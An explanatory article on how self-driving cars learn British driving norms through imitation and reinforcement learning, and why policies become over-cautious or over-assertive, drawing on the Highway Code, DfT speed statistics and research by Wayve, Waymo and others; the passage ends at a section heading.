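# How self-driving cars learn human driving norms, and why some drive too slowly or too fast

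## What does a self-driving car need to know besides the rules?

A self-driving car can do all of the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions, without anyone inside having to watch the road. Engineers call the hardware and software that do this an automated driving system. The system has to obey traffic law and also get along with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who rely on many habits that aren't written into law.

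In Britain, where traffic keeps to the left, a car turning right into a side road has to cross the oncoming lane. Rule 180, in the *Using the road (159 to 203)* section of the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, instructs the driver to wait for a "safe gap" but gives no figure in metres or seconds. An oncoming car at 30 mph covers about 13.4 metres every second, so if the turn takes five seconds, the driver needs at least 67 metres of clear road, plus a margin. The driver has to judge the size of that margin, because waiting for a 200-metre gap may take most of the rush hour, while accepting 70 metres will make an oncoming driver brake.

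In its *Guide to assessment and marking* for examiners, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the driving test, defines a good right turn as one that doesn't make others stop, slow down or swerve. Examiners apply this standard with some flexibility. If a learner looks properly before pulling out of a junction but misjudges an approaching car's distance, so that it has to slow without any danger, the examiner records a minor fault, and a candidate can collect fifteen of those and still pass. DVSA also reminds examiners that people retaking the test after a driving ban will often use gaps more skilfully than a learner would, and tells them not to penalise this, so the right gap depends partly on who is driving.

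### Law, advice and habit

The Highway Code mixes law with advice. According to its *Introduction*, rules that use "MUST" or "MUST NOT" in capitals restate legal requirements, and anyone who breaks one commits a criminal offence. Rules that use "should", "do" or "do not" are advice. Nobody can be prosecuted just for ignoring advice, but a court can take this into account when deciding who was liable for a crash.

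A single rule can contain both a requirement and advice. At a zebra crossing, a striped crossing without traffic lights, drivers MUST give way once a pedestrian has moved onto the stripes, and "should" give way to a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. Most people can tell at a glance whether somebody at the kerb is waiting to cross or waiting for a friend. To follow the advice, a self-driving car has to predict what that person intends to do.

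Since 29 January 2022 the Highway Code has also contained a "hierarchy of road users". It places those most at risk in a collision, such as pedestrians and cyclists, at the top, and gives the most responsibility for reducing danger to those whose vehicles can do the most harm. Two of the rules introduced with it affect the right turn. Drivers should give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, the road the driver is turning into, and should not cut across a cyclist who is going straight ahead. A car turning right therefore needs more than a gap between the oncoming cars. If a pedestrian is about to step into the side road, the car will have to stop halfway through the turn, with its side facing the oncoming traffic.

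Other rules leave more to the driver's judgement. The speed limit is law, but under Rules 125 and 146 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, it is a maximum, not a target. Drivers should go slower on bends, in bad weather, at night and around pedestrians, but they have to judge how much slower. Rule 126 provides one test, which is whether they can stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. But under Rule 169, they should also avoid holding up a long queue of traffic, which the Code does not define, and if necessary should pull in where it is safe and let people pass.

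Legal rules in the Highway Code are not always more exact than its advice, so engineers can't simply code the law as hard limits and leave the rest to a more flexible method. Driving "without reasonable consideration for other road users" is an offence, but no sensor can measure reasonable consideration. Meanwhile, some of the most precise numbers are only advice, including the 1.5 metres of room for a cyclist when overtaking at up to 30 mph and the two-second gap behind the vehicle in front on fast roads.

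A self-driving car also needs to know what people actually do. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) sorts the rules of the road into four layers: physics limits what drivers can do, law covers what they must do, official guidance covers what they should do, and social norms cover what they tend to do. A driving norm is an expectation about how to drive that road users share, whether or not any law states it. The layers often agree. Keeping to one side of the road began as a convention, and Tennant and colleagues point out that such conventions became rules over time and were then built into the layout of the roads. A car that learned to keep left by copying drivers would behave the same as one that learned it from the Highway Code.

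Driving norms differ most visibly from the rules on speed. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) reports that 43% of cars at its monitored sites broke the limit on 30 mph roads in 2024, and 44% did so on motorways. The sites use automatic counters away from junctions, sharp bends and speed cameras, where little restricts drivers' speed, so the department expects speeding across the whole network to be lower. In a survey by the RAC, a motoring organisation, the most common reason motorway speeders gave was that they drove according to the speed of other road users, which is a clear example of a norm.

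More than half of the cars still kept to the limit, and the average car on the motorway sites was doing 68 mph in a 70 limit, so a self-driving car that obeys the law there will be driving like many of the cars around it. Speeding has also become less common since 2018, when the shares of cars over the limit were 51% and 50%. On 20 mph roads, however, 76% of cars were over the limit, although the department warns that its few sites are mostly through routes and don't represent 20 mph streets in general. A law-abiding car on a road like that may well hold up the traffic behind it.

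A car needs to know about this norm even if it never speeds itself. About 4% of cars at the 30 mph sites were more than 10 mph over the limit. At 40 mph, an oncoming car covers the 67 metres from the earlier example in under four seconds, but the turn takes five seconds. A system that assumes everyone else obeys the limit would pull out in front of that car.

Flashing headlights are a smaller but in some ways harder case. Under Rule 110 of the Highway Code, drivers should flash their lights only to let others know that they are there, and under Rule 111 nobody should treat a flash as an invitation to go. British drivers often ignore this. Tennant and colleagues note that they flash to wave each other through, and also to bully slower drivers out of the way. Suppose an oncoming driver slows and flashes at a car waiting to turn right. Turning because of the flash alone would go against official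 advice, but the government's page for test candidates, *Car driving test*, lists waiting unnecessarily for someone who has clearly given way as a common fault. A good human driver checks that the other car is really slowing down and that no cyclist is coming up beside it before turning.

Norms also vary from place to place. Pittsburgh drivers often let the first car waiting to turn left cross the oncoming lane as the lights go green, a custom called the "Pittsburgh left". A British driver turning right couldn't count on the same courtesy. In earlier survey research that Tennant and colleagues cite, 88% of 8,971 people across 15 countries agreed that the road has unwritten rules, but such rules are hard to write down. One computer scientist at a self-driving company complained to the researchers that the law is incomplete and that people often work out who was to blame only after a crash,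 when he wanted to be told "in advance".

### Who is doing the driving

Many cars now on sale can steer and control their own speed without being self-driving. In the House of Commons Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), David Wong of the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the British motor industry's trade body, divided driving into control (steering, accelerating and braking) and monitoring (paying attention to the road). By his test, a system that does both is an automated driving system. If a human still has to monitor the road, the system is driver assistance, and under Rule 150 of the Highway Code the human remains responsible for the vehicle.

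The industry also uses a 0-to-5 scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over when the system asks. A level 4 car drives itself only within set limits, such as particular roads, speeds or weather, but never needs a human to take over within them. A level 5 car would be able to drive anywhere in any conditions. Steve Gooding of the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, gave the same MPs a more memorable version, "hands off, eyes off and nod off".

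Product names are a poor guide to whether a car drives itself. In 2021, when Tennant and colleagues were writing, the American company Waymo was running taxis with no driver in part of Phoenix, Arizona, while Tesla was selling an upgrade called "full self-driving", which was only driver assistance. The difference matters when a car does something alarming, because with driver assistance a human was supposed to be watching and could have prevented it.

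Tests of automated driving systems often include a safety driver, a trained person who watches the road and can take control from the system. Each takeover is called an intervention. The system is meant to drive alone eventually, but nobody yet knows whether it can, which is why the safety driver is there.

### Two ways to build the system

Engineers build these systems in two main ways. A modular system divides the work among separate programs. One turns the data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects with positions and speeds, another predicts where each object will go next, a third plans the car's path using rules that engineers have written, and a fourth converts the plan into steering and braking. At the right turn, a modular system might estimate that an oncoming van will arrive in six seconds and keep the car waiting because its code requires at least seven. If the car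 waits too often, an engineer can find that minimum in the code and lower it.

The alternative is to train one neural network end to end, so that it takes in sensor data and outputs the path or the controls. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training. No line of code specifies the minimum gap the car will accept. The car will still take some gaps and let others pass, but engineers have to find its minimum by testing.

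In *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) say that predefined rules handle unexpected situations poorly. They say end-to-end networks handle complicated scenes better but work as a black box, and other road users may find the resulting car hard to understand or predict. Many designs fall between the two. Wang and colleagues propose one with a module for guessing what other road users intend and another for scoring how far the car intrudes on their right of way. Both modules feed a decision-maker that learns.

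A self-driving car's policy is the learned function that turns what the car senses into what it does. In imitation learning, engineers train the policy to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. In reinforcement learning, they train it by trial and error to maximize a reward, which is a score that weighs progress against collisions, broken rules and discomfort. Neither method comes with a definition of good driving. Wang and colleagues observe that a driver who meets the same situation twice may act differently each time, so a recording of one right turn shows a gap that one driver took but not which other gaps would have been fine. With a reward, engineers must decide for themselves how many seconds of waiting the car should save to justify a slightly higher chance of making someone brake.

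### Too cautious and too assertive

A self-driving car, like a learner driver, can get the right turn wrong by waiting too long or by pulling out too soon. The DVSA's marking guide has a heading for "undue hesitation", and stopping to wait when it is safe and reasonable to go is a serious fault, so doing it once fails the test. The agency still considers hesitation less dangerous than pulling out in front of someone, which can endanger them directly. It thinks hesitation is unlikely to be dangerous in itself unless it encourages other people to put themselves at risk, for example by overtaking where they shouldn't.

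For self-driving cars, over-cautious driving means waiting, slowing or stopping where a careful and competent driver would go. Over-assertive driving means going faster, closer or sooner than the law or a careful and competent driver would allow. Both definitions use the careful driver as the standard, not the average one. A car that drives at the 70 mph limit on a clear motorway therefore isn't over-cautious, even if other cars are passing it, and speeding up to 78 to match them would be over-assertive.

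A car can be too cautious or too aggressive because of its training, its design or a misreading of the scene. A car that lets several usable gaps pass before turning right may have learned from timid drivers, its engineers may have set the minimum gap too high, or its sensors may have registered a parked van as moving. A car that darts across in front of a bus may have learned from hurried drivers, been trained with a reward that gave too much weight to progress, or underestimated the bus's speed by 10 mph. Someone watching from the pavement can't tell these causes apart. Engineers need to identify the cause from the car's records before they change anything, because a longer minimum gap won't fix a car that misjudges the speed of buses.

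## How does a car learn from human drivers, and which faults does it copy?

Imitation learning starts with recordings of people driving. Several times a second, a computer in the car saves the data from the cameras and other sensors, along with what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. At ten records a second, an hour of driving gives 36,000 pairs of a situation and an action. Engineers then train the policy on these pairs. This method, also called behaviour cloning, dates back to 1988, when Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to follow a lane.

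### From recordings to a policy

Training needs a loss, which is a number that measures how far the policy's action is from the human's. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write the goal like this:

θ* = arg min_θ Σᵢ ℓ(π(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

In this formula, oᵢ is what the sensors recorded at moment i, cᵢ is a route instruction such as "turn right at the next junction", and aᵢ is what the driver did. The policy is π, the numbers inside its network are θ, and ℓ is the loss. Training adjusts θ to make the total loss over all the recordings as small as possible. The policy needs the route instruction because drivers who approach the same junction may turn left, turn right or go straight on, and the camera image doesn't show where each driver is heading.

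The training program takes a small random batch of records (120 at a time in Codevilla and colleagues' work), runs them through the network and calculates the loss. It then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each number in the network would reduce the loss, and adjusts the number by a small amount in that direction. After many thousands of rounds, the policy's actions come close to the human ones. Engineers keep some recordings out of training and use them to check the policy as it learns. If the loss on these recordings starts to rise, the network has begun to memorise its training data, and engineers stop training.

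If the drivers in the recordings mostly turned right when the nearest oncoming car was at least six seconds away, the policy will do roughly the same. It will also copy whatever they did when an oncoming driver flashed their headlights. The car doesn't have to drive during training, so it can't hit anything. But the loss contains no term for the law, so a legal duty, official advice and a bad habit all count equally as things the driver did.

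### Whose driving Wayve uses

Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, builds end-to-end driving systems for carmakers. In a 2025 Ingenia profile, *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, Wayve's chief executive Alex Kendall recalls a first demonstration in which a car learned to drive in a day from camera footage, with occasional corrections from a safety driver. A later model, trained on less than 40 hours of driving that employees had collected around Cambridge, could get round the block and respond properly to traffic lights. By mid-2025 Wayve was training on tens of petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Much of it came from Wayve's own chauffeurs and safety drivers, and more came from Asda, Ocado and DPD delivery vans.

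Wayve selects which of these recordings to train on. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall explains that the company's software groups similar recordings and picks out the unusual ones. Engineers also look for scenarios that the current system handles poorly and build the next round of training around them. For events too rare or dangerous to record, such as near-collisions, Wayve generates artificial video with a model called GAIA. Its policy therefore learns from more professional driving and more difficult moments than a random sample of British driving would contain.

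Some of the results look like driving norms. Kendall told the House of Commons Transport Committee in 2022 that Wayve's system had learned when to overtake a double-parked bus. He also said that when one bus driver waved an arm out of the window, the car slowed and let the bus pull out. This anecdote comes from the head of the company, and the car may have been reacting to the bus starting to move rather than the wave. In the Sequoia interview, he describes cars that edge forward at blind turns until they can see, as many human drivers do. He credits this to training the system to predict how a scene will develop, so it isn't simply a copied habit. The Ingenia profile doesn't give Wayve's training loss or how much of the car's behaviour comes from imitation.

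### How small mistakes grow

A competent driver is nearly always near the middle of the lane and at a sensible distance from the car in front, so the recordings mostly show the road from those positions. A policy that copies this driver will still sometimes make small mistakes, which can grow through what engineers call compounding error. If the car drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, its camera shows a view that appears in few recordings, so the policy's next action is less reliable and may take the car further off course.

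Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the expected total cost of a drive under the policy, and J(π*) is the same for the human. T is the number of decisions in the drive, each of which can cost between 0 and 1. ε is the chance that the policy makes a mistake in the kind of situation the human met. Because T is squared, doubling the length of a drive can quadruple the policy's extra cost over the human's.

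A longer drive gives a car more chances to make a first mistake and more time to keep making mistakes afterward. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) quantifies this. In a drive of T steps, the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and a car that never recovers is wrong from then on, for T−t+1 steps. A policy that decides ten times a second and makes a mistake once in 100,000 decisions, or about once in three hours, would average about 1.8 wrong decisions in a one-minute drive and about 7.2 in a two-minute drive if it never recovered. If it recovered immediately after every mistake, the averages would be 0.006 and 0.012.

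Real cars usually recover, at least from small errors, so T²ε is a worst case. But the formula explains why a policy can do very well on recordings and badly on the road. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), named after a widely used driving simulator, describes a low loss on held-back recordings as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a policy can drive. Developers also have to test the policy by letting it drive.

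One remedy is to deliberately add mistakes to the recordings. Codevilla and colleagues added noise to the controls while their demonstrator was driving, so that the car repeatedly drifted slightly and the demonstrator had to correct it. These corrections gave the policy examples of how to recover.

Ross and colleagues proposed another remedy, called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Engineers first train a policy on human driving. They then let the policy drive, record the situations it gets into, and ask a human what the right action would have been in each one. They add the answers to the data, retrain the policy and repeat the process. The extra cost is then about uTε, where T is the length of the drive, ε is now the error rate in situations that the car itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the human drives from then on. For a 20-centimetre drift,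 u is small because a human would correct it in a second or two, and the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the drive. If the car pulls out in front of a bus, u is very large because even a perfect driver taking over at that moment may not be able to prevent a crash.

Asking people to label thousands of situations is expensive. A safety driver's corrections can partly replace those labels, as in Wayve's first demonstration, because each intervention records how a person recovers from the policy's mistake. However, a good safety driver intervenes early, so even these recordings contain few examples of recovering from a serious mistake.

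Developers now do more of this in simulation. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) describes two recent methods, CAT-K and RoaD, that train a policy further on its own simulated drives but keep those drives close to the human's route. The paper's own method is for predicting vehicles' paths. It lets the prediction drift, then trains the model to return to what the human did next. In 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA published a guide to training driving models further in closed loop, meaning in a simulation that responds to the car's actions. *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on adapting the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot to such simulations, cites the guide.

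Theorists disagree about how badly errors have to compound. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that training with a different loss function can limit total error to linear growth with the length of the task, provided that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Their imitators did no worse on longer tasks in tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. When the demonstrator's actions vary, as human drivers' do, total error can again grow with the square of the task's length.

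By contrast, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions lie on a continuous scale, as steering angles do, there are problems in which the error grows exponentially, even though the demonstrator and the task look harmless. This doesn't mean every car will behave this way, because the proof concerns the worst problems of this kind, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the premise that better training on the same recordings can't remove the problem in general, and it offers two remedies. One is to collect more varied recordings, which is also the purpose of adding noise to the controls. The other is to have the policy choose several actions at a time and carry them out as a block.

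### When drivers disagree

Even a perfect copy of the recordings can be a bad driver if the people in them did different things. Suppose that 100 drivers wait to turn right and meet the same gap. Half of them stay where they are, at 0 mph, and the other half go at 20 mph. Many simple policies use a squared-error loss, which is the square of the difference between the policy's speed and the driver's. If the policy chooses speed v, its average loss is:

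½(v − 0)² + ½(v − 20)² = (v − 10)² + 100

The loss is 200 if the car waits or goes at 20 mph, but only 100 if it goes at 10 mph. So training produces a car that crosses at 10 mph, which none of the drivers did. This is more dangerous than waiting or going at 20 mph, because the turn takes twice as long as it did for the drivers who went, and a gap that was just big enough for them is half the size the car needs.

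Codevilla and colleagues used the absolute difference between the car's output and the human driver's, instead of the squared difference. If half the drivers wait at a gap and half go at 20 mph, every speed from 0 to 20 mph then has the same average loss of 10. If 51 drivers wait and 49 go, the loss is lowest at 0 mph, because the median speed minimises this loss, not the mean. The car then waits at every gap of this kind instead of crawling across.

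A better solution is for the policy to predict how likely each action is. Engineers can divide speed into narrow bands and have the network give a probability for each. They then use a logarithmic loss, which is low when the policy gave a high probability to what the driver did. For the 100 drivers, the best answer is 50% for waiting, 50% for 20 mph and nothing for 10 mph, with an average loss of 0.69. If the policy instead gives 20% to 10 mph and 40% to each of the real choices, the loss rises to 0.92. Training therefore pushes the policy away from the speed that nobody drove. This is the loss that Foster and colleagues analysed.

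The car still has to choose one action. Suppose that at each gap in traffic, 51% of human drivers would wait and 49% would go. A car that always takes the most likely action would never go, whereas fewer than 4% of humans would let five gaps in a row pass if they decided afresh at each one. So a policy can predict human driving accurately and still be over-cautious. Picking at random according to the probabilities fixes this, but a policy that picks again ten times a second may set off, brake and set off again in the middle of the junction. To avoid this, the policy needs to predict whole paths several seconds long, choose one and keep to it unless something in the scene changes.

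### The car that won't set off

If a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and records data ten times a second, it produces 300 records of a stationary car. In 299 of them, the driver's next action is to stay put. A policy that ignores the light and learns "if the speed is zero, don't move" will match the driver in 99.7% of these records, but it will never leave the junction. Researchers call this the inertia problem.

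Imitating drivers can lead to causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the driver's action but doesn't cause it. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found that giving a policy more information can make it drive worse, because more of the clues it could learn from are false. The car's own speed is one of these false clues, but engineers can't leave it out because, as Codevilla and colleagues point out, the policy needs it to learn when to accelerate or brake to reach the right speed.

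Codevilla and colleagues measured the inertia problem in the CARLA simulator in 2019. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a computer program that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian and followed the rules. They then tested the policies on trips through two small towns with no, moderate or heavy traffic. A trip failed if the car had a significant collision or ran out of time. They classified a failed trip as an inertia failure if the car had sat still with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds of the trip.

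The share of trips that failed in this way rose with the amount of training data. In most conditions the best policy was trained on only 10 hours of driving, because the extra hours mostly repeated similar situations. The demonstrator was a program that drove correctly, so the policies learned to hesitate from examples of good driving rather than from a nervous human.

To fix this, the researchers made the network estimate the car's speed from the camera image as a second task. This made it rely more on cues like traffic lights and free road and less on the speedometer, though some cars still got stuck. In a new town with new weather, the share of successful trips rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 54% to 56% in moderate traffic and from 13% to 24% in heavy traffic.

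They also trained two policies on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random numbers that set the network's starting values and the order of the records. One braked less and rear-ended other vehicles more often. The other crashed less but ran out of time more often, because it tended to stop when nothing threatened it. So the same recordings can produce an over-assertive car or an over-cautious one by chance, and engineers who train only one policy won't know whether another run would have produced the other kind.

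Later work has tried to address both faults together. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues that speeding the car up just to stop it getting stuck may cause collisions, and proposes finding the inputs that cause the driver's actions and training the policy only on those. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) adds that the more information a policy receives about its own state, such as its speed and previous commands, the more often it will meet a combination of inputs that the recordings barely cover. Closed-loop training addresses the problem more directly. If a car sits through a green light in simulation, engineers have the situation that was missing from the data and can train the car to go.

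### Copying drivers who speed

A policy can also learn to speed by copying its demonstrators accurately, whereas in these examples it did things they didn't do. At the Department for Transport's sites, 43% of cars broke the 30 mph limit and 76% broke the 20 mph limit. How much a policy speeds after learning from drivers like these will depend partly on the loss.

Training with a squared-error loss teaches a policy to drive at the average speed. At the 30 mph sites that was 30 mph, so the policy would drive at about the limit. An absolute-error loss teaches it the median speed, which was within the limit on the 30 mph roads but over it on the 20 mph roads. Training a policy to predict probabilities and choose according to them works best at the right turn, but it also copies speeding most faithfully. That policy would speed about as often as people do, and would copy even the 10% of cars on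 20 mph roads that were more than 10 mph over the limit.

The policy would also learn when people speed. On 30 mph roads, 42% of cars were over the limit between 6am and 5pm, compared with 56% between 6pm and 5am. The department suggests that lighter traffic makes this possible. A policy that learned to drive faster on dark, empty streets would copy drivers accurately but go against the Highway Code's advice for night driving. On single-carriageway roads with a 60 mph limit, only 9% of cars were speeding and the average speed was 51 mph, so copying would do little harm there.

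Using professional drivers may help, but it isn't guaranteed to. On 30 mph roads, 45% of vans exceeded the limit, a slightly higher share than for cars. However, delivery drivers whose employer shares their recordings with Wayve may well be more careful than the average van driver.

A policy could learn rolling stops, in which a driver slows down at a stop sign without quite stopping, in the same way (Tesla has had to recall cars over this behaviour). The loss makes this worse because it depends only on the size of the error. A policy that rolls over the line at 3 mph when the human stopped gets the same loss as one that drives at 27 mph when the human drove at 30, although only the first has broken the law.

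Companies can delete bad driving from the training data, but they may lose much of the data. Removing every speeding car from recordings like the department's would leave 57% of the data from the 30 mph roads and 24% from the 20 mph roads. A company would have to record more than 400 hours on those 20 mph roads to get 100 hours of driving within the limit. Codevilla and colleagues used a demonstrator that never broke the rules, but still cut over 400 hours of data to 100 when they removed simulation failures, duplicates and edge cases.

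Deleting speeders from the training data also removes examples of drivers correcting their speed. Without examples of people who notice they are doing 34 mph in a 30 limit and slow down, a policy that picks up speed on a hill may not have learned to correct it. The remaining data may also be unrepresentative. If most of the people who kept to 20 mph were stuck behind a bus, the policy could learn to do 20 only when there is a bus in front, another case of causal confusion.

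Engineers could keep the recordings and reduce any speeds above the limit to the limit. But a driver who did 36 mph reached the next junction earlier than a car doing 30 would, and the gap in traffic they used may be gone by the time the slower car arrives. Engineers could also add a rule check on top of the policy, or combine imitation with a reward that penalises speeding. All of these methods depend on knowing the right limit for every stretch of road. If the map still lists 30 mph for a street where the council has since introduced a 20 mph limit, a filter meant to remove speeding drivers will keep those who did 28.

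## Do self-driving cars test the rules by trial and error?

Self-driving cars do learn by trial and error, but they make almost all of their errors in computer simulations. In a few early experiments, a real car learned this way at low speed, with a safety driver ready to take over. There is no known case of a car in public service varying its speed on purpose to learn what a rule allows. But companies keep many details of their training private, so it could have happened without being reported.

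Trial and error would also be a poor way to learn the rules. A car that tried driving at 36 mph in a 30 mph limit would usually just arrive a little sooner, so a system that learned from the result would learn to speed. To prevent this, engineers have to add a penalty for speeding to the reward, which means they must already know the limit. Trial and error then teaches the car only how to collect the most reward under that penalty.

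Deployed cars still supply training material, but through their mistakes rather than through experiments. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's software searches the millions of miles its cars drive each week for undesirable behaviour.

### How a car learns from reward

For example, a simulated car might be waiting to turn right. Several times a second, the policy receives a description of the scene and gives a probability for each action, such as 70% for waiting and 30% for pulling out. The computer picks an action at random according to these probabilities. The simulator then moves everything forward by a fraction of a second and calculates the reward for that moment.

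The random choice lets the car explore. If the computer always picked the most probable action, a policy that began by waiting would never be trained on what happens when the car goes.

Training aims for the highest total reward over the whole drive:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

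A crash may come two seconds after the decision that caused it, so the training program needs a way to trace the crash back to that decision. Many systems use a second network that estimates the value of each situation, which is the total reward the car can expect from then on. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of about 100 papers, give a common formula for judging an action:

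A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of the situation before the action, V(s′) is the value afterwards, and r is the reward in between. If A is positive, things went better than expected, and the program makes that action more likely in similar situations, while a negative A makes it less likely.

Suppose the second network scores waiting at the junction at 6 points. The car pulls out and gets halfway across with a clear road ahead, which the network scores at 9. With no reward in between and γ close to 1, A is about 3, so the car will pull out a little more often in scenes like this. If an oncoming van had been close, the score might have dropped to −50. A would then be about −56, and the car would become less likely to pull out in front of vans at that distance.

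If the program drives dangerously but avoids a crash by luck, it could learn the wrong lesson. A popular algorithm called proximal policy optimization therefore discourages the program from changing an action's probability by more than about 10% or 20% in one round of updates. The program's behavior changes slowly, over a very large number of attempts.

### How one weight changes the driving

A simple reward for driving might look like this:

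reward = w₁ × progress − w₂ × collision − w₃ × rule broken − w₄ × discomfort

Progress could be the number of metres driven along the route. The other three terms are 1 when the car hits something, breaks a rule or brakes too hard, respectively, and 0 otherwise. Engineers choose the weights, w₁ to w₄.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a reward of this kind to train simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia. A car gained 0.25 points for each waypoint it reached, and the waypoints were about five seconds apart. At the strictest settings, a car lost 2 points for hitting another vehicle at 22 mph, and the collision ended the drive. It lost 1 point for crossing a red light and 0.01 for each tenth of a second of harsh acceleration, braking or cornering. Running a red light therefore cancelled the points a car would gain in about 20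 seconds of driving.

To see what a weight does, suppose that going now is worth 10 points, waiting is worth nothing and a collision costs 100,000. If the car estimates the chance of a collision as p, the expected value of going is:

10 − 100,000p

This is positive only if p is below 1 in 10,000. But suppose the car's sensors are noisy, and its estimate of p never falls below 2 in 10,000, even when the road is empty. Going is then worth 10 − 20 = −10 points, so the car waits forever.

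If passengers complain, engineers might cut the penalty for a collision to 20,000 points. At a risk of 2 in 10,000, going is then worth 6 points, so the car sets off. But the change also makes the car pushy, because it will now take any gap with an estimated risk of up to 5 in 10,000. If a fleet made 10,000 turns a day at the highest risk it accepts, and its estimates were right, it would have about five collisions a day instead of one.

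If the real risk on the empty road was one in a million, better sensors would have let the car go without making it accept riskier gaps in traffic.

The value of going also depends on the traffic. Suppose the 10 points represent ten seconds saved, at one point per second. In heavy traffic, the next usable gap may be a minute away, so going now would be worth 60 points. Even with the original collision penalty of 100,000 points, the car would then accept a collision risk of nearly 6 in 10,000. Like some human drivers, it would take bigger risks in rush hour, even without being explicitly programmed to do so.

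Trained policies respond to weights roughly like this. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated car a random collision weight, and 49% of collisions involved at least one of the tenth of cars with the lowest weights. The effect of a weight can level off, though. Cars with a very low penalty for hitting the edge of the road hit it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of its maximum made no difference. The researchers suspect this is because a car gains little by hitting the edge.

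### Fifteen minutes on a private road

Wayve's first demonstration used trial and error on a road. For *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues fitted a camera to a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, and trained it on a 250-metre stretch of private road with a safety driver. The policy started from random numbers, so at first it couldn't steer. The reward was forward speed, and each attempt ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. In effect, the car's score was the distance it covered before an intervention.

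To make the car explore, the program added random noise to the policy's steering and speed. The team had to tune the noise carefully, because more of it gave the car more to learn from but made it harder for the safety driver to predict what the car would do. After each attempt, the safety driver moved the car back to the middle of the lane while its computer spent about 25 seconds updating the policy. If someone else wanted to use the road, the safety driver could cancel the attempt so that the car didn't learn from it.

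The car needed an intervention about every 7 metres when it steered randomly and about every 23 metres when it went straight ahead at a constant speed. In the best run with ordinary camera images, it covered 143 metres per intervention after 35 attempts and 37 minutes. When another network compressed the images first, in the best run the car drove all 250 metres without help after 11 attempts and 15 minutes.

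*Is there a better way for autonomous cars to learn to drive?*, an article from the law firm Osborne Clarke, compared learning by trial and error to learning to ride a bicycle. The comparison is fair for following a lane at walking or jogging speed, but a car that learned to turn right this way would make its mistakes in traffic.

The Twizy could discover only which actions made the safety driver take over, so it didn't learn any rules about speed limits or priority. Kendall and colleagues point out that a car with this reward might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK. They also note that the reward becomes less informative as the car improves. A car that needs help once every 1,000 miles has to drive about 1,000 miles to learn from one more intervention.

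### Adding a reward to imitation

Four years later, researchers at Waymo combined trial and error in simulation with imitation learning. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded in San Francisco, which they cut into ten-second scenes. They trained a policy to maximize:

expected total reward + λ × log-probability of the human's actions

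The second part is ordinary imitation learning, and λ controls how much it counts. The policy can learn from both parts in common situations, but it has to rely mainly on the reward in rare ones, where there are few human examples. The reward penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and had no terms for progress, traffic rules or comfort.

The researchers compared this policy with three others. One copied the recordings, one imitated human drivers while driving in simulation, and one learned only from the reward. The results below are for policies trained on the most difficult 10% of scenes. A failure means the car hit something or left the road.

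| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recordings | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Reward and copying | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

Combining imitation with the reward worked best in the hardest scenes, but imitation in simulation had slightly fewer failures overall. The policy that learned only from the reward covered much less ground than the human drivers, which isn't surprising because the reward didn't penalize driving slowly. In one scene it slowed down in a junction and another vehicle hit it from behind. When the researchers gave the combined policy a small reward for progress, it covered more distance with little loss of safety, but a large reward made its driving worse.

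The collision in the junction may not be a fair test, however, because other road users in this simulation repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. A real driver behind the car might have braked. The researchers examined 40 failures by the combined policy, and in 15 of them a replayed road user ran into the car after the car had deviated from what the human driver did.

### Practising against copies

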